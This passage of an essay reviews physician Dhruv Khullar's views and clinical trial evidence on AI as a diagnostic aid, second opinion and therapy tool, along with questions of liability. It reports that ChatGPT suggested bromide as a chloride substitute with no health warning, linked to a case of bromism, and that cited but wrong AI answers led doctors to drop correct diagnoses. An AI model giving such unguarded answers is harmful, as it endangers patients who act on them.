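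The man's doctors never saw the conversation, but inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They thought the original answer had probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, it also offered bromide. It added that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This supports Khullar's broader point, because a doctor would have asked, but it is weak evidence about the models people were using by the time Khullar told the story. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI referred to its terms of service, which state that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment.

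Khullar has also met a patient whom ChatGPT probably helped. A middle-aged man's leg swelled months after he took a supplement that a friend had recommended and people on social media had praised. ChatGPT suggested a blood clot, which an ultrasound confirmed when Khullar saw him in the emergency room. Neither case proves much, but counting the harms of chatbots without counting patients like him will make the tools look worse than they are.

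### AI as a guide

Khullar's third idea comes from Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. Dhaliwal recommends wayfinding, which means using AI to suggest the next useful step in a diagnosis instead of asking it for the final answer. AI might propose a test or point out a recent study the doctor had missed. Dhaliwal was CaBot's opponent in the New England Journal of Medicine in October 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, he and CaBot independently received the same case, a 36-year-old man with sepsis. They reasoned differently and reached comparable diagnoses, according to Caruso.

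With Khullar's breathless patient, wayfinding might have meant asking the model, after the diuretics failed, what else could explain the symptoms and which test would distinguish between the possible causes. If asked for a diagnosis on the first day, the model would have had the least information to work with.

In his practice, Khullar reaches a conclusion before asking AI for a second opinion, which he uses to test that conclusion and check for anything he missed. He regards the output as another piece of data, like a lab result or a CT scan. He suggests that patients use AI to prepare for appointments by having it look over their records, explain their care and propose questions for the doctor.

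Some evidence supports preferring the next step to the final answer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises two randomized trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% while those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. The trials used different tasks and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

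Buckley and colleagues found that o3 chose an appropriate next test in 98% of cases. On their scale, a plan got full marks if it included the tests the patient actually had, no matter how many others it added. A doctor who followed such a plan might find the disease but also order many unnecessary tests. A list of possible diagnoses doesn't necessarily help either. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received one did only 2.5 points better than physicians without AI, a difference within the range of chance.

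*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Khullar's second-opinion habit. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They answered alone first, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a program that ran on the model Llama-4 Scout in this test, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. These results support the habit, though the questions were exam-style.

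### Which decisions should stay with doctors

Khullar expects AI to take over what he calls transactional care, such as a repeat prescription or a quick check on a sprained ankle. On The Minor Consult, he mentioned a pilot in Utah that lets an AI handle certain prescriptions automatically. He also sees great potential for AI to translate for patients who don't speak English. He believes people will still lead the care of cancer or advanced heart failure, because someone has to manage uncertainty, weigh the patient's values and take responsibility. Some emergency patients cannot type or talk. As an example of what doctors should offer, he describes a woman who quit drinking after a hard conversation with her doctor, who then kept checking on her through a night of withdrawal.

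He goes further, saying that clinicians and patients must always be the final arbiters. The best argument against this rule is that it can reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92% in the trial where it barely helped physicians. The difference was smaller with CORA, but its published counts imply that it was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the dermatologists would have done better to accept every answer it gave. When they were wrong and it was right, they changed to its answer only 64% of the time. Values matter in choosing a treatment, but they don't affect whether a patient has interstitial lung disease.

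Sánchez describes a trial in which a system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its readings. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets set with the FDA, the US drug and device regulator. Leaving out the doctor suits a narrow task with a clear answer, but not a frightened patient with six vague symptoms, and someone still has to gather the facts on which the high scores depend.

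The opposite criticism is that Khullar trusts AI too much, because he relies on doctors to recognise its bad answers. CaBot impressed him partly because it cited the literature. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, doctors often gave up correct answers when they thought CORA's citations supported a wrong one. On 48 occasions a physician started with the right answer and CORA offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small and the misleading answers may have come on harder questions, but these doctors had formed their own view first, as Khullar does. His other remedy is training doctors to use the tools, but Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled even physicians with such training.

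This second criticism does more damage to his practical advice. It suggests that a doctor whose answer differs from the AI's should open the cited paper before accepting the AI's answer. It does not justify giving up second opinions, since the gains in that trial were nearly five times the losses.

Khullar told Tradeoffs in October 2025 that AI was not yet good enough to deliver the final diagnosis reliably, every time and at scale. Later tests add evidence on this question but do not settle it. Buckley and colleagues ran CaBot on a newer model, GPT-5.4, with summaries of 72 patients whom doctors had been unable to diagnose despite extensive tests. It named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them. These were 13 of the 26 patients whom specialists had fully evaluated and diagnosed, and 33 of the 46 for whom the researchers had only a suggested diagnosis to compare with its answer. In Chanda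 and colleagues' tests on dermatology cases published after the models' training, GPT-5 with a search tool answered 80.5% of open-ended questions correctly.

Diagnosing half of a group of patients whose own doctors could not is remarkable, but one wrong answer in five is too many to act on without checking. No physician meets the standard of "every time" either. Stronger models have since appeared, and it is useful to compare them with the doctors who would otherwise make the decision.

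### Therapy chatbots and regulation

Two years after Khullar's article on AI and mental illness, his Cornell colleague David Scales asked him on Tradeoffs what would hold AI accountable for serious failures, such as cases of psychosis or suicide. Khullar said that the FDA and other regulators were still working out how to deal with these technologies, and that the courts would probably settle much of the question of liability. He added that companies might partly regulate themselves, as OpenAI did when it introduced parental controls after some adolescents had very bad experiences. He hoped for rules that would keep AI safe without holding back innovation.

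This was more a forecast than a proposal, and the courts are a slow and uncertain remedy, because someone must first be harmed and then show that the chatbot caused it. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, reported a case of psychosis that began in connection with chatbot use, but they called the wider reports anecdotal and considered the chatbots' role in them unclear. A mental health crisis may have several other possible causes, and, as the bromide case shows, there may be no record of the conversation. Respondents to Khullar's liability survey most often blamed the physician, but no physician is involved when someone confides in a chatbot at home. That leaves the company, and Khullar did not say what its duties should be.
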